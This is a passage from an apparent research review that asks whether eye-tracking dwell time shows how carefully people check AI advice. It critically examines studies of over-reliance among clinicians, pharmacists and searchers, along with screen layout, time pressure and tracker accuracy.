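| Wrong | Wrong | 88 | 3.9 s | 2.5 s | 71 s |

The doctors diagnosed 57% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. In cases with a wrong suggestion, they looked at the findings for the right diagnosis for 6.3 seconds when they got the diagnosis right and 3.9 seconds when they got it wrong. In Staal and colleagues' model, this pattern was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005 for the interaction between suggestion and outcome).

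This is the clearest link in any of these studies between dwell time and catching a wrong suggestion, and it is for time spent on the decisive evidence rather than the whole page. It is too weak to judge an individual. The standard deviation of dwell time across the 22 successes was 5.1 seconds, so many doctors who overcame the suggestion looked at the key findings for no longer than those who didn't. The accuracy figures for each case also imply that 14 of the 22 successes came from four cases, and if the key phrases in those four were longer, they would have taken longer to read. Staal and colleagues adjusted for the case, which should have removed some of this effect.

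The doctors who stayed wrong looked at the contradicting findings for as long as doctors given a correct suggestion did, and longer than they looked at the findings that supported the wrong diagnosis. They seem to have read the contradicting findings without understanding what they meant, like the pilots who looked at the wrong autopilot mode.

It is unclear whether the doctors looked longer before or after they began to doubt the suggestion, as with the programmers who went back to a faulty line. The total times suggest that doubt played a part. Doctors who overcame a wrong suggestion took 15 seconds longer than those who didn't, but spent less than three of those seconds on the marked phrases. Staal and colleagues conclude that the extra looking was probably part of recognising and revising a wrong suggestion, and that knowing the particular disease may matter a great deal. If so, telling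 a doctor without that knowledge to look for another two seconds would achieve little.

### Wrong advice from an AI

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of a simpler kind of checking. Thirty pharmacists compared a photo of a filled pill bottle with a reference photo of the drug that should be in it, then clicked accept or reject. Each pharmacist did this 200 times, 100 of them with an AI that put a tick or a cross next to the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line. Half of the pharmacists also saw a chart of how certain the AI was. The AI's advice was right 79% of the time, because the researchers deliberately included many of its mistakes.

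Pharmacists looked longer at both photos when the advice was wrong. Their median dwell on the photo of the bottle was 1.30 seconds with wrong advice and 0.81 seconds with right advice, and on the reference photo it was 0.54 and 0.41 seconds. At least some of the pharmacists must have reacted to something that didn't fit.

However, Tsai and colleagues did not separate the wrong advice that pharmacists rejected from the wrong advice they followed, so the long looks could have been equally common in both. The AI's mistakes may also have involved pills that are hard to identify, which people would look at longer whatever the AI advised.

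The comparison between the two kinds of help is more informative because the researchers assigned it at random. Pharmacists who saw the certainty chart looked at the bottle for longer (a median of 0.92 seconds, compared with 0.80 without the chart). The team reported separately that the chart also protected pharmacists against advice to approve a wrongly filled bottle, whereas wrong advice without the chart lowered accuracy. The group that looked longer therefore also made better decisions, but the chart may have caused both, since it warned pharmacists directly when the AI was unsure. Pharmacists with the chart generally decided faster even though they looked at the pills for longer, so someone measuring only response time might have concluded that they were checking less.

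The researchers discarded unusually long dwell in any region as measurement error, which probably affected the dwell figures. About 13% of the 6,000 trials are missing from the final data, and some of these may have been the pharmacists' most careful checks.

*Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, compared gaze with errors. Eighteen people operated a juice-mixing machine while wearing augmented-reality headsets, which display text and images over the real surroundings. An AI assistant gave them instructions in a chat window, and the correct manual was open beside it. In the first task, three of the assistant's 16 instructions were wrong. Rejc made the errors plausible, but participants could find them by consulting the manual or thinking about the machine.

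Eleven of the 18 people followed at least one wrong instruction, and four followed all three. The number of wrong instructions they followed was practically unrelated to how long they looked at the manual (ρ = −0.10, p = 0.71) or at the chat window (ρ = −0.13, p = 0.60). Here ρ is a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two quantities show no tendency to rise or fall together. The people who followed wrong instructions looked at the manual slightly longer on average (333 seconds, compared with 289 for the others), though this difference could easily be chance.

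With only 18 people, the study can't rule out a moderate link, since its correlation of −0.10 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4. The measure was also very coarse because it added up several minutes of looking at the manual, although only the seconds spent on the pages for the three wrong steps could have revealed an error. Someone who read the manual closely for the 13 correct steps and trusted the assistant on the other three would have had a long dwell time and still over-relied on every wrong step. Rejc also counted people as over-relying if they checked the manual and followed the wrong instruction anyway, so looking at the right page would not always have helped.

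A trust questionnaire predicted who would follow the AI's wrong instructions better than gaze did. People who reported more trust in the AI followed more of them (ρ = 0.59, p = 0.01). But they filled in the questionnaire after the task, when people who had just caught the assistant's mistakes trusted it less. Among those who followed no wrong instructions, average trust fell from 2.98 before the task to 2.17 after it, on a five-point scale.

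### Can gaze predict who decides correctly?

In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 54 people each judge whether 12 factual claims were true, with supporting evidence on the screen. Four claims came without AI advice, four with right advice and four with wrong advice. The researchers trained several computer models to predict from eye movements and pupil size whether each decision was correct. Most of the models were right about 79% of the time, and Sun and colleagues conclude that "eye-tracking carries robust information about whether a decision is correct".

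That conclusion doesn't hold. People made the right decision in 78% of trials without AI, 77% with correct advice and 82% with wrong advice, so a program that ignored the eye-tracking data and always predicted "correct" would also have been right about 79% of the time.

A better measure in this situation is the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve shows how a model's hits and false alarms change as the researcher raises or lowers the threshold for an alarm. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen correct decision a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 1 means the model always ranks the correct decision higher, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

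For example, suppose a model scores five decisions by how likely they are to be correct. The four correct decisions score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the wrong one scores 0.75. If the model labels everything above 0.5 as correct, its accuracy is 80%, although it misses the only mistake. Its AUC is 0.5, because the wrong decision scores higher than two of the correct ones and lower than the other two.

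These are the results for Sun and colleagues' models when they used only eye-tracking data from all the trials:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always predicts "correct" (for comparison) | 79% | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression | 57% | 0.59 |
| Support vector machine | 79% | 0.49 |
| Random forest | 79% | 0.62 |
| Extra trees | 79% | 0.62 |
| AdaBoost | 79% | 0.57 |
| XGBoost | 78% | 0.62 |
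| Neural network | 79% | 0.54 |

The best models had an AUC of 0.62, meaning they ranked a correct decision above a wrong one 62% of the time, and the worst did no better than chance. Logistic regression had by far the lowest accuracy but separated correct from incorrect decisions better than the support vector machine. In the trials with wrong advice, which matter most for over-reliance, AUCs ranged from 0.46 to 0.61.

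Some of this weakness comes from the task, which has only two possible answers, so a person who guesses is right half the time. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed, an accuracy of 79% would mean that people knew 58% of the answers and guessed the other 42%, getting half of those right. Even a perfect detector of guessing would then reach an AUC of only about 0.87, because it couldn't tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones. The models still scored far below 0.87.

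The procedure may also have made people more careful than usual. After every trial with AI advice, the researchers asked whether the AI's answer had seemed correct. Once participants had answered that question, they knew that the advice might be wrong and that they would be asked again, which gave them a good reason to compare the advice with the evidence. This may explain why wrong advice didn't reduce accuracy at all. It would also make gaze less useful as a predictor, because if almost everyone checks, careful and careless people differ little.

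Sun and colleagues found that people fixated on the evidence more often when the advice was wrong than when it was right. The pharmacists reacted the same way. Averaged over many trials, gaze seems to respond to conflict between advice and evidence, but it doesn't seem to show reliably whether a particular person resolved the conflict.

### Lesions that radiologists looked at and missed

Radiologists have studied missed errors with eye trackers for much longer. Their task resembles checking an AI's claim that an image is clear, since the abnormality is either there or not and researchers can find out which. In *RadAI* (2026), a paper about training radiologists, the researchers list three ways to miss a lung nodule, a small spot that can be an early cancer:

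- In a search error, the reader never fixates the nodule.
- In a recognition error, she fixates it without recognising it.
- In a decision error, she recognises it as a possible nodule but dismisses it.

Gaze data identify search errors well. *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning* explains that people have to look directly at small, faint targets such as nodules to see them, so a reader whose eyes never came near one almost certainly didn't consider it. Recognition and decision errors are harder to tell apart because the reader looked at the target in both cases. Researchers commonly separate them by dwell time, with a threshold of about a second, assuming that a reader who lingers has noticed something. A long look at a missed nodule therefore counts as a decision error, whether or not the reader noticed anything.

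Manning and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that radiologists looked longer at places where they missed an abnormality than at places where they correctly found one. If dwell time directly measured successful checking, they should have looked longer at the abnormalities they found.

People can also look directly at something and miss it because they are searching for something else. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules. The last case included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists didn't notice it. Most of those 20 had looked straight at it. The experiment adapted the gorilla from Simons and Chabris's video to test experts doing a familiar task. Someone checking an AI summary for wrong numbers might similarly look straight at an invented quotation without noticing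 it.

In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes that supposedly came from an AI. They told the radiologists, accurately, that the boxes marked 80% of the lesions. When a box marked a real lesion, the radiologists spent on average 4.9 seconds longer reading the image and 1.3 seconds longer looking at the lesion than they did without the boxes. They also found the lesion sooner and looked at more of the lungs, a pattern the researchers call "find fast, verify thoroughly".

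| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median reading time, lesion marked: without boxes | 10.2 s | 4.4 s | 8.6 s |
| Median reading time, lesion marked: with boxes | 14.6 s | 5.2 s | 13.2 s |
| Correct when the AI marked the lesion: without boxes | 70% | 82% | 64% |
| Correct when the AI marked the lesion: with boxes | 83% | 99% | 85% |
| Correct when the AI missed the lesion: without boxes | 58% | 67% | 42% |
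| Correct when the AI missed the lesion: with boxes | 67% | 17% | 58% |

All three radiologists did better when the AI was right. When it missed the lesion, radiologists 1 and 3 did slightly better than without the boxes. Radiologist 2 fell from 8 correct out of 12 to 2, apparently taking the absence of a box to mean that the lungs were clear. Radiologist 2 was also the fastest reader of the three, which might suggest that hurrying was the problem.

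The reading times for images with missed lesions complicate that explanation. An appendix gives radiologist 2's median time on these images as 5.0 seconds in one session and 11.7 in the other. The appendix's session labels seem to be swapped, because its figures for the marked lesions are the reverse of those in the main table. If so, radiologist 2 spent more than twice as long on these images with the boxes switched on but found a quarter as many lesions. The figures cover only eight images, so they can't support a general rule.

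Practice may explain some of the longer reading times. The radiologists always saw the images with boxes first and read the same images without boxes at least two weeks later, when they knew the software and might have remembered some of the images. Matsumoto and colleagues contrast their results with a mammography study by Gommers and co-workers, in which AI support made readers look longer at lesions, cover less of the breast and read more accurately, so more coverage isn't always better. Extra looking time can also go to the software itself. In *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, AI support for reading dental X-rays increased the time people spent looking at the user interface from 2.3 to 5.5 seconds, but didn't significantly increase the time they spent looking at the X-ray.

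### Hard errors take longer to miss

People look longer at difficult items and also get them wrong more often, so longer looks can be correlated with more mistakes even if looking longer always helps.

In a hypothetical study, reviewers check AI summaries seeded with easy errors (wrong dates) and hard errors (wrong conclusions from a table). Some reviewers look at an error for longer than others, and there are 100 looks of each length.

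| Kind of error | Dwell | Caught | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 4 s | 75 | 25 |
| Easy | 8 s | 85 | 15 |
| Hard | 12 s | 35 | 65 |
| Hard | 16 s | 45 | 55 |

Within each kind of error, the reviewers who looked four seconds longer caught 10 more errors out of 100. But if the researcher doesn't know which errors are hard and pools all 400 looks, the researcher will find that reviewers caught 80% of the errors when they looked for 8 seconds or less and 40% when they looked for 12 seconds or more. A straight line fitted to the pooled data falls by 3.5 percentage points per extra second, even though the catch rate rises by 2.5 points per second within each kind. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

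The example also reproduces Manning's result. The average look lasted 8.8 seconds for a caught error and 11.8 seconds for a missed one. Someone who saw only these averages might conclude that people should stop looking sooner.

Difficulty has this effect on looking in practice. In *Changes in Visual Attention Patterns for Detection Tasks*, six people searched simulated breast images for lesions. On the denser images, where tissue hides more, they searched longer and made more fixations overall, but they took longer to reach the lesion and fixated on it fewer times. A researcher who measured only total gaze on the image would have missed this drop in attention to the lesion. Swaroop and colleagues cite a similar result by Levy and co-workers, in which people annotating clinical notes with AI help spent more time on the items where the AI was wrong but were still less accurate on them.

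Differences in skill can also mean that people who look longer are less accurate. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* (Amani-Beni, Darouei and colleagues, 2025) covered 19 studies with 573 participants. Experts read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, faster and more accurately than beginners, and looked sooner at the parts that mattered. Ranking hospital staff by time spent on each recording would probably put some of the best readers near the bottom.

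Some of the bias makes looking seem more useful than it is. Conscientious people may look for longer and also do other things that catch errors, such as working out the answer themselves before reading the advice. In that case, part of the 10-point gain in the example would come from the other habits of people who look for eight seconds. Comparing errors of equal difficulty removes one source of confusion, but not this one or reverse causation. A reviewer who has already spotted a wrong date may spend four more seconds confirming it, so that her dwell time is long because she caught the error.

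### Changing how long people have

To find out whether time itself matters, researchers have to control it. They can randomly assign people to time pressure or a forced wait, so that the groups are otherwise alike.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had participants solve logic puzzles by using a list of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a wrong one 20% of the time, and, the other 20% of the time, a second-best one that would still work. One group saw the AI's advice with the puzzle, another answered first and could change their answer after seeing the advice, and a third got a random mixture that included some puzzles without AI. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed.

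In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between periods with and without on-screen timers. One timer gave a recommended limit of one minute per puzzle.

| | Time per puzzle, no timers | Over-reliance, no timers | Time per puzzle, timers | Over-reliance, timers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice with the puzzle | 48 s | 51% | 39 s | 56% |
| Own answer first | 65 s | 37% | 56 s | 42% |
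| Mixture | 61 s | 59% | 44 s | 65% |

Everyone worked faster with the timers, and over-reliance rose by five or six percentage points in every group. For people who saw the advice with the puzzle, the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). This was partly because people who had worked with timers kept working quickly after the timers disappeared, so the periods without timers were not a clean comparison.

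The second experiment avoided this by assigning each of 316 people to work for 20 minutes either with or without timers. This time, people who saw the advice with the puzzle relied significantly more on bad advice when they had timers (p = 0.008). This is the best evidence in these studies that having less time causes people to accept more of an AI's errors.

However, this evidence is about time pressure, which does more than shorten the time available. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier research in which deadline stress narrowed people's attention and reduced their working memory. Some of the extra over-reliance may also have been reasonable, because accepting a second-best medicine that works lets a hurried person move on to the next patient.

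The first experiment also shows that comparing groups by how long they take can mislead. Without timers, people in the mixture group spent 13 seconds longer per puzzle than those who saw the advice straight away, and followed more bad advice. Their average includes puzzles without AI, which took longer, so it is a poor measure of how long they considered the advice. Swaroop and colleagues report that slower individuals in the second experiment relied less on bad advice, but their figures (r = −0.04, p = 0.0008) can't both be right. With 138 people, a correlation that small would have a p-value of about 0.64. The −0.04 may be the slope of a line rather than a correlation.

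Specialists reacted less clearly to time pressure. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the expert switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38.

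The 38 harmful switches make up about 7% of all assessments, and the rate was about the same with and without time pressure. With so few cases, though, only a large increase would have been detectable. The 7% understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Under time pressure, the experts' estimates seemed to be further from the truth when they followed wrong advice. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), another paper on pathologists working with AI, found that time pressure significantly increased how far people moved their estimates towards the AI's. That measure can register small shifts that never cross the threshold, which may be why it detected an effect that the count of switches did not.

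Swaroop and colleagues summarise an experiment by Cao and co-workers in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Time pressure sometimes increased reliance on the AI and sometimes reduced it, depending on the task and on whether the pressure came before or after the advice. People who rush their own answer may be unsure of it and welcome the AI's, but if they have little time to consider the advice, they may keep the answer they already have.

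### Making people wait

Fewer researchers have tested the effect of giving people more time. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Rastogi and co-workers found that giving people more time for a task reduced anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. People with more time made decisions that agreed better with their own knowledge.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, imposed pauses when people trusted the AI very little or a great deal. Their participants were laypeople who answered science questions and doctors who diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. On each of 30 problems, each participant gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and then made a final choice. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

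The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. The forced pauses reduced over-reliance but did not help with the opposite problem of people rejecting the AI's right answers. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 38% in inappropriate reliance, comes from showing people explanations for and against the AI's answer, not from the pauses.

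A pause is a fairly clean way to change decision time because it adds no new information about the problem. But a pause just after an AI's answer could also hint that something is wrong, particularly if it appears only sometimes. Researchers could separate this effect from the effect of extra time by giving some people the same hint without a wait.

Other ways of making people think harder have had mixed success. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, people who had to answer before seeing the advice, a form of "cognitive forcing", took longer and relied less on bad advice. But they also made the decision in a different order, which gave them an answer of their own to compare with the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become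 violent. The measures were least effective for people who don't enjoy thinking hard.

Experiments like these change how much time people have to decide, but they don't control where people look, so they can't show what happens when people look at the evidence for longer. An imposed wait lengthens visible time and decision time even if the person spends it looking at her phone. To learn whether looking helps, researchers would have to record gaze during the pause and see whether over-reliance falls most among people whom the pause prompts to look at the evidence again. Even then, those people would have chosen to look, so something else about them might explain the result. To settle the matter, an experiment would have to control how long the evidence stays on the screen, using errors whose difficulty the researchers already know.

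## How do visibility, screen layout and the tracker itself distort dwell time?

Two people who check an answer equally carefully can have very different dwell times because their screens showed different amounts of it or because the tracker placed their gaze on the wrong line. These distortions can be larger than the effects researchers look for. For example, programmers looked about 39% longer at code with an AI label, while users of one search page looked four times as long at the part visible without scrolling as at the rest.

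### What was on the screen

Gaze dwell on an item can't last longer than the item is visible on the screen, and the designer often determines how long that is. Chatbots often hide their sources behind a button, long reports continue past the bottom of the window, and a code suggestion disappears when the programmer types past it.

He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, tested the effect of where an AI search assistant shows details of its sources. They asked 394 people to question the assistant about a controversial topic, such as universal health care, and then write a short essay. One group saw no sources. The other four could see the same details of each source: its title, website and an extract. People moved the mouse over these details an average of 3.8 times when they were behind a button and 5.2 times when they were in a card that popped up over a citation. When the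 details were always visible, the average was 26.7 times for a list under the answer and 24.0 for a sidebar next to it.

A researcher who didn't know the layouts might mistake the fivefold difference between these groups for a difference in care. Some of the mouse movements over the visible cards were probably accidental, since a cursor can cross a card on its way to the box for the next question. In every layout, most people never clicked through to a source, and the group that clicked most averaged 0.85 clicks per person. The sidebar group came to agree more with the claims about their topic than the group without sources did, so sources may make an answer more persuasive even when few people open them.

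He and Liu recorded mouse movements rather than gaze, and the mouse position doesn't reliably show where people are looking. In *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements on Search Engine Results Pages*, Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva (2025) tracked both for 47 people on 2,776 pages of shopping results. The cursor was on average 373 pixels from the point of gaze, about 10 cm on their 17-inch monitor. Huang and co-workers had earlier found a distance of 178 pixels. Even the smaller distance is several lines of text, so hovering over a paragraph is weak evidence of reading it.

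### How well does visible time track gaze?

A script in the page can measure how long each item is on the screen, without a camera. It records each item's position when the page loads and every scroll and zoom after that, so a researcher can work out what was visible at any moment. *Towards Better Measurement of Attention and Satisfaction in Mobile Search* (Lagun, Hsieh and colleagues, 2014) compared such a log with gaze data from 24 people who searched for simple facts on a phone, which showed three or four results at a time.

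Lagun and colleagues found that a panel of facts in search results was visible for far longer than people looked at it. When the panel answered the question, it was on the screen for 3.96 seconds on average, and people looked at it for 0.64 seconds. When it was irrelevant, its visible time rose to 5.38 seconds. They write that gaze time rose too, but the average in their table is 0.62 seconds, practically the same as before.

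Across all results, visible time and gaze time had a correlation of 0.55, so one accounted for about 30% of the variation in the other. Lagun and colleagues first weighted visible time by how much of the result was showing and how much of the screen it filled. If half of a result is showing and it fills 40% of the screen for ten seconds, it counts as two seconds (10 × 0.5 × 0.4). They then divided each result's weighted time by the total for all the results on the page, to correct for differences in reading speed. These two steps raised the correlation to 0.69, which accounts for about 48% of the variation.

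They also report a correlation of 0.97, but only after sorting the data into ten groups and averaging within each, which removes most of the differences between individual looks. A company comparing two designs over thousands of visits could perhaps rely on that figure, but a manager checking whether one employee read one answer should use the lower correlation.

Even 0.69 is probably too optimistic for ordinary work. The participants were in a laboratory, with the phone fixed to a stand and a short task to finish, so they had little opportunity to leave the answer open and do something else.

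### Absence, thinking and other windows

To avoid counting time when someone is away, many workplace logs use an idle cut-off, which stops the clock when the person hasn't touched the mouse or keyboard for a set time. But people often don't touch either one while reading. Lagun and colleagues cite a study by Guo and co-workers in which the time people spent inactive on a web page was closely related to how relevant the page was.

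In an invented example, a 200-word AI answer fits on one screen. One person reads every word in 50 seconds without moving the mouse. Another glances at it for five seconds, then leaves for five minutes to get coffee.

| | Gaze on the answer | No cut-off | 30-second cut-off | Two-minute cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reader | 50 s | 50 s | 30 s | 50 s |
| Coffee drinker | 5 s | 305 s | 30 s | 120 s |

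The short cut-off makes the two people look the same, and the long one gives the coffee drinker more than twice the reader's time. No cut-off recovers the five seconds. The right cut-off depends on how long the text takes to read, so a single cut-off will be too short for some answers and too long for others.

Focus logs record which window or browser tab a person is working in. Dwell time for the chatbot's window therefore excludes time spent on email, but also time spent checking the answer against a document in another window. If someone reads the answer for 20 seconds and then compares it with a PDF for 90, the log shows only 20 seconds for the chatbot. Someone who reads the answer for 30 seconds and never opens the PDF appears to have checked it more closely.

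Visible time does at least include any thinking that people do while looking away from the screen, which gaze dwell leaves out.

### Being at the top

Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, measured how people divide their gaze between an AI summary and the usual ten search links below it. Thirty-six people each did ten searches on copies of Google's result pages. On average they looked at the summary for 27.3 seconds and at all ten links together for 14.8 seconds, although the links took up 2.7 times as much space and contained 2.8 times as many words.

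About 44% of each page was above the fold. Over the whole session, people spent 340 seconds looking at that part and 82 seconds looking at the rest. The average fixation lasted 232 ms in both parts, so the lower part got less viewing time because people made fewer fixations there.

The summary was always at the top, so the experiment can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of position. Allawati and colleagues suspect interest also contributed, because in earlier research people paid more attention to the first link than to the advertisements above it. They compare their results with those of a 2020 study by Wu and colleagues, which included pages with a short direct answer at the top.

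| Page | Share of fixation time on the answer or summary | Share on the first link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Links only | – | 31% |
| Direct answer above the links | 50% | 20% |
| AI summary above the links | 59% | 9% |

The pages and participants differed between the two studies, so small differences in their results mean little. But a plain answer at the top received half of all the looking. Most of the AI summary's share could therefore come from its being an answer in the place people look first, which is weak evidence of whether they trust it.

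Eight participants mentioned the need to check AI summaries, and one described using the links to confirm what the summary said, so some of the 14.8 seconds on the links may have been spent checking. But Allawati and colleagues didn't score whether anyone caught an error, and they had removed the source references from the summaries because the references were hard to combine with the eye tracker.

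Position affects dwell time differently on a phone. Lagun and colleagues found that almost 70% of looking fell on the top half of the screen, and that the second result got a larger share than the first. They think the second result stays in view longer because people scroll in short steps, and that people watch it as it slides fully onto the screen.

### Side by side, stacked or highlighted

When an answer and its source sit side by side, comparing them produces transitions, which are moves of the eye from one area to the other. When the source is below the answer, the reader may have to scroll until the answer is off the screen and remember the figure she is checking. Her record then contains one transition and a lot of scrolling, even if she compared several figures. Counting transitions would therefore favour the side-by-side layout, however closely people checked.

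Highlights change where people look first, as the AI's boxes did for radiologists, and may lead them to miss what isn't marked. If an interface highlights the claims that the AI is unsure about, people will probably look longer at those claims and may spend less time on the others. Total dwell time could stay the same while people become less likely to catch an error in an unmarked sentence.

### Correcting for length and size

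Longer texts take longer to read, so researchers often divide dwell time by word count. Suppose people look at a 60-word answer for 12 seconds and a 200-word answer for 20. The longer answer got more total time but only 0.1 seconds a word, compared with 0.2 for the shorter one. Normal silent reading takes about 0.2 to 0.34 seconds a word, so people can't have read all of the longer answer at a normal pace.

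Allawati and colleagues also corrected dwell time for word count. The summary got 170 ms a word and the ten links together got 34. But each link taken alone got between 36 and 100 ms a word, so all ten individual figures are higher than the figure for the group. This is probably because each link's average excludes people who never looked at it. Only 25 of the 36 participants count towards the tenth link's average. Leaving out the others' zero dwell times makes a neglected item look better read than it was.

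Dividing dwell time by word count also makes sense only if time grows in proportion to length. Part of the time doesn't, because a reader has to find her place, recall the question and decide what to do however short the answer is. Someone who spends 8.6 seconds on every answer plus 0.057 seconds per word will take 12 seconds over 60 words and 20 seconds over 200, which are the times in the example. The drop from 0.2 to 0.1 seconds a word could therefore come from one person reading both answers in the same way.

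Dwell time per word is most misleading for evidence. If only one sentence in a ten-page report is relevant, a good checker may go straight to it and skip the rest, so her dwell time per word for the report is close to zero. The word count should at least exclude words that never appeared on the screen. If a reader spends 20 seconds on a 200-word answer and never scrolls down to the last 80 words, she spends about 0.17 seconds on each of the 120 words she could see, rather than the 0.1 seconds per word given by counting all 200.

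The usual correction for size divides an area's share of dwell time by its share of the screen. A panel that covers 30% of the screen and gets 45% of the dwell time has a ratio of 1.5. If people looked around at random, the ratio would be 1.

If a panel fills 30% of the screen and gets 45% of the looking time, the ratio of those shares is 1.5. Looking at random would give a ratio of about 1, but people don't look at random. If the top half of a phone screen gets 70% of all looking, its ratio is 1.4 regardless of what it shows, so 1.5 would be unremarkable for a panel there. The ratio also depends on blank space. If a designer trims the panel's margins so that the same text covers 20% of the screen, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.25 even though people read it the same way. And if the 30% panel was on the screen for only half the time, its expected share of looking was 15%, which makes the ratio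 3.

Dividing dwell time by word count suits text that people are meant to read in full, while dividing it by area suits pictures and maps better, because people can look anywhere in them. Neither method makes dwell time on a paragraph comparable with dwell time on a chart.

### A preview that speeds up the first look

An interface can also change dwell time by adding something to read. In *When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026), 72 people shopped in a test store with a chat assistant. In some tasks the assistant only recommended products, and in others it put them in the cart and chose the shipping, though people could undo this. Half of the people got only short messages about what the assistant was doing, while the other half also got a preview of each action and a reason for it.

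| Effect of adding the preview and reason | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Dwell on the chat, when the assistant only recommended | 4.7 s longer |
| Delay before looking at the cart or controls, after the assistant acted | 331 ms shorter (95% interval 266 to 396) |
| Moves of gaze between chat and controls, when the assistant acted | About 30% fewer |
| Chance of reversing one of the assistant's choices | No reliable change (p = 0.84) |

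The longer dwell on the chat may only be the time it took to read the extra text. At normal reading speeds, 4.7 seconds is enough to read 14 to 23 words, and a preview with a reason could easily be that long.

The researchers call the delay before the first look verification latency and treat it as the time people take to confirm what the assistant has done. A preview tells people what is about to change, so they know where to look, which would explain why they looked there a third of a second sooner. But the measure stops at the first look, so it doesn't show how well they checked. They also looked back and forth between the chat and the controls less often. The researchers describe this as streamlined checking, but people who felt reassured and checked less would also switch less often.

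The number of reversals doesn't show which it was, because people may reverse a good choice as a matter of taste and leave a bad one alone. The paper's questionnaire results also need some caution, since it reports an average of 5.18 for one rating on a scale it describes as 1 to 5.

### Easier to read or less checked?

Dwell time is a poor way to compare two interfaces because good design and careless reading both make it shorter. Suppose people read a 100-word answer once in a dense block, at 200 words a minute, which takes 30 seconds. With a clearer layout, they read it at 300 words a minute, which takes 20 seconds, then spend another eight seconds going back to check 40 of the words. Their total dwell time is 28 seconds, slightly less than with the dense block, although they checked more.

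Longer dwell is no easier to interpret. Allawati and colleagues found that, within each participant's own searches, people spent more time on the links when they rated the results as less relevant (r = −0.33), probably because they were still looking for an answer. In the shopping experiment, tasks took about 26 seconds less when the assistant acted on people's behalf. Some of that difference must have been clicking that people no longer had to do, so it doesn't show that they were less careful.

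Correcting for word count doesn't help here, because both layouts contain the same words. A researcher would need to know how long people take to read each layout without checking it, or how many errors they catch with each.

### How far off is the tracker?

Manufacturers state a tracker's accuracy as an angle at the eye. The equivalent distance on the screen is the viewing distance multiplied by the tangent of that angle. At 65 cm, an error of 0.5 degrees is about 0.57 cm, or 18 pixels on a 27-inch monitor that is 1,920 pixels wide. Lines of text on a web page are often only 24 pixels apart.

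| Average error | On the screen | Pixels | Lines of text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5° | 0.57 cm | 18 | 0.8 |
| 0.8° | 0.91 cm | 29 | 1.2 |
| 1.0° | 1.13 cm | 36 | 1.5 |
| 1.4° | 1.59 cm | 51 | 2.1 |

Allawati and colleagues accepted calibrations with errors between 0.5 and 0.8 degrees, and the shopping study used a tracker with a stated accuracy of 0.5 to 1.0 degrees. Even a 0.5-degree error can place a look on the wrong line if the error is vertical. Larger text reduces this risk. When Tang and colleagues tracked programmers repairing AI-written code, they set the font to 20 points, which puts lines about 32 pixels apart with normal spacing.

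Webcam tracking needs no special equipment, so researchers can study people at home. Tsai and colleagues used a commercial webcam system, Labvanced, for their trial with pharmacists, and describe it as comparable to laboratory trackers. Kaduk, Goeke and colleagues (2023) tested Labvanced next to a laboratory tracker in *Webcam eye tracking close to laboratory standards*. Its average error was about 1.4 degrees, which is two lines of text on the example monitor and roughly half a degree worse than the laboratory device.

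If the tracker places every look 18 pixels too low, it counts looks at the bottom line of a five-line paragraph toward the paragraph below, and the five-line paragraph loses a fifth of its dwell time. If the error is 51 pixels, it loses two fifths. It also gains looks that belong to the paragraph above, so its total may seem normal.

Researchers often add a margin around each area to catch looks recorded just outside it. The shopping study's margins were 5 to 10 pixels, which is less than its tracker's error on most desktop screens. This matters much more for a single sentence than for a large chat panel. Neighbouring areas should have a blank gap between them of about twice the tracker's error, which is 36 pixels for a good laboratory tracker and 102 for the webcam. These figures use the average error, so some looks will still be recorded further off.

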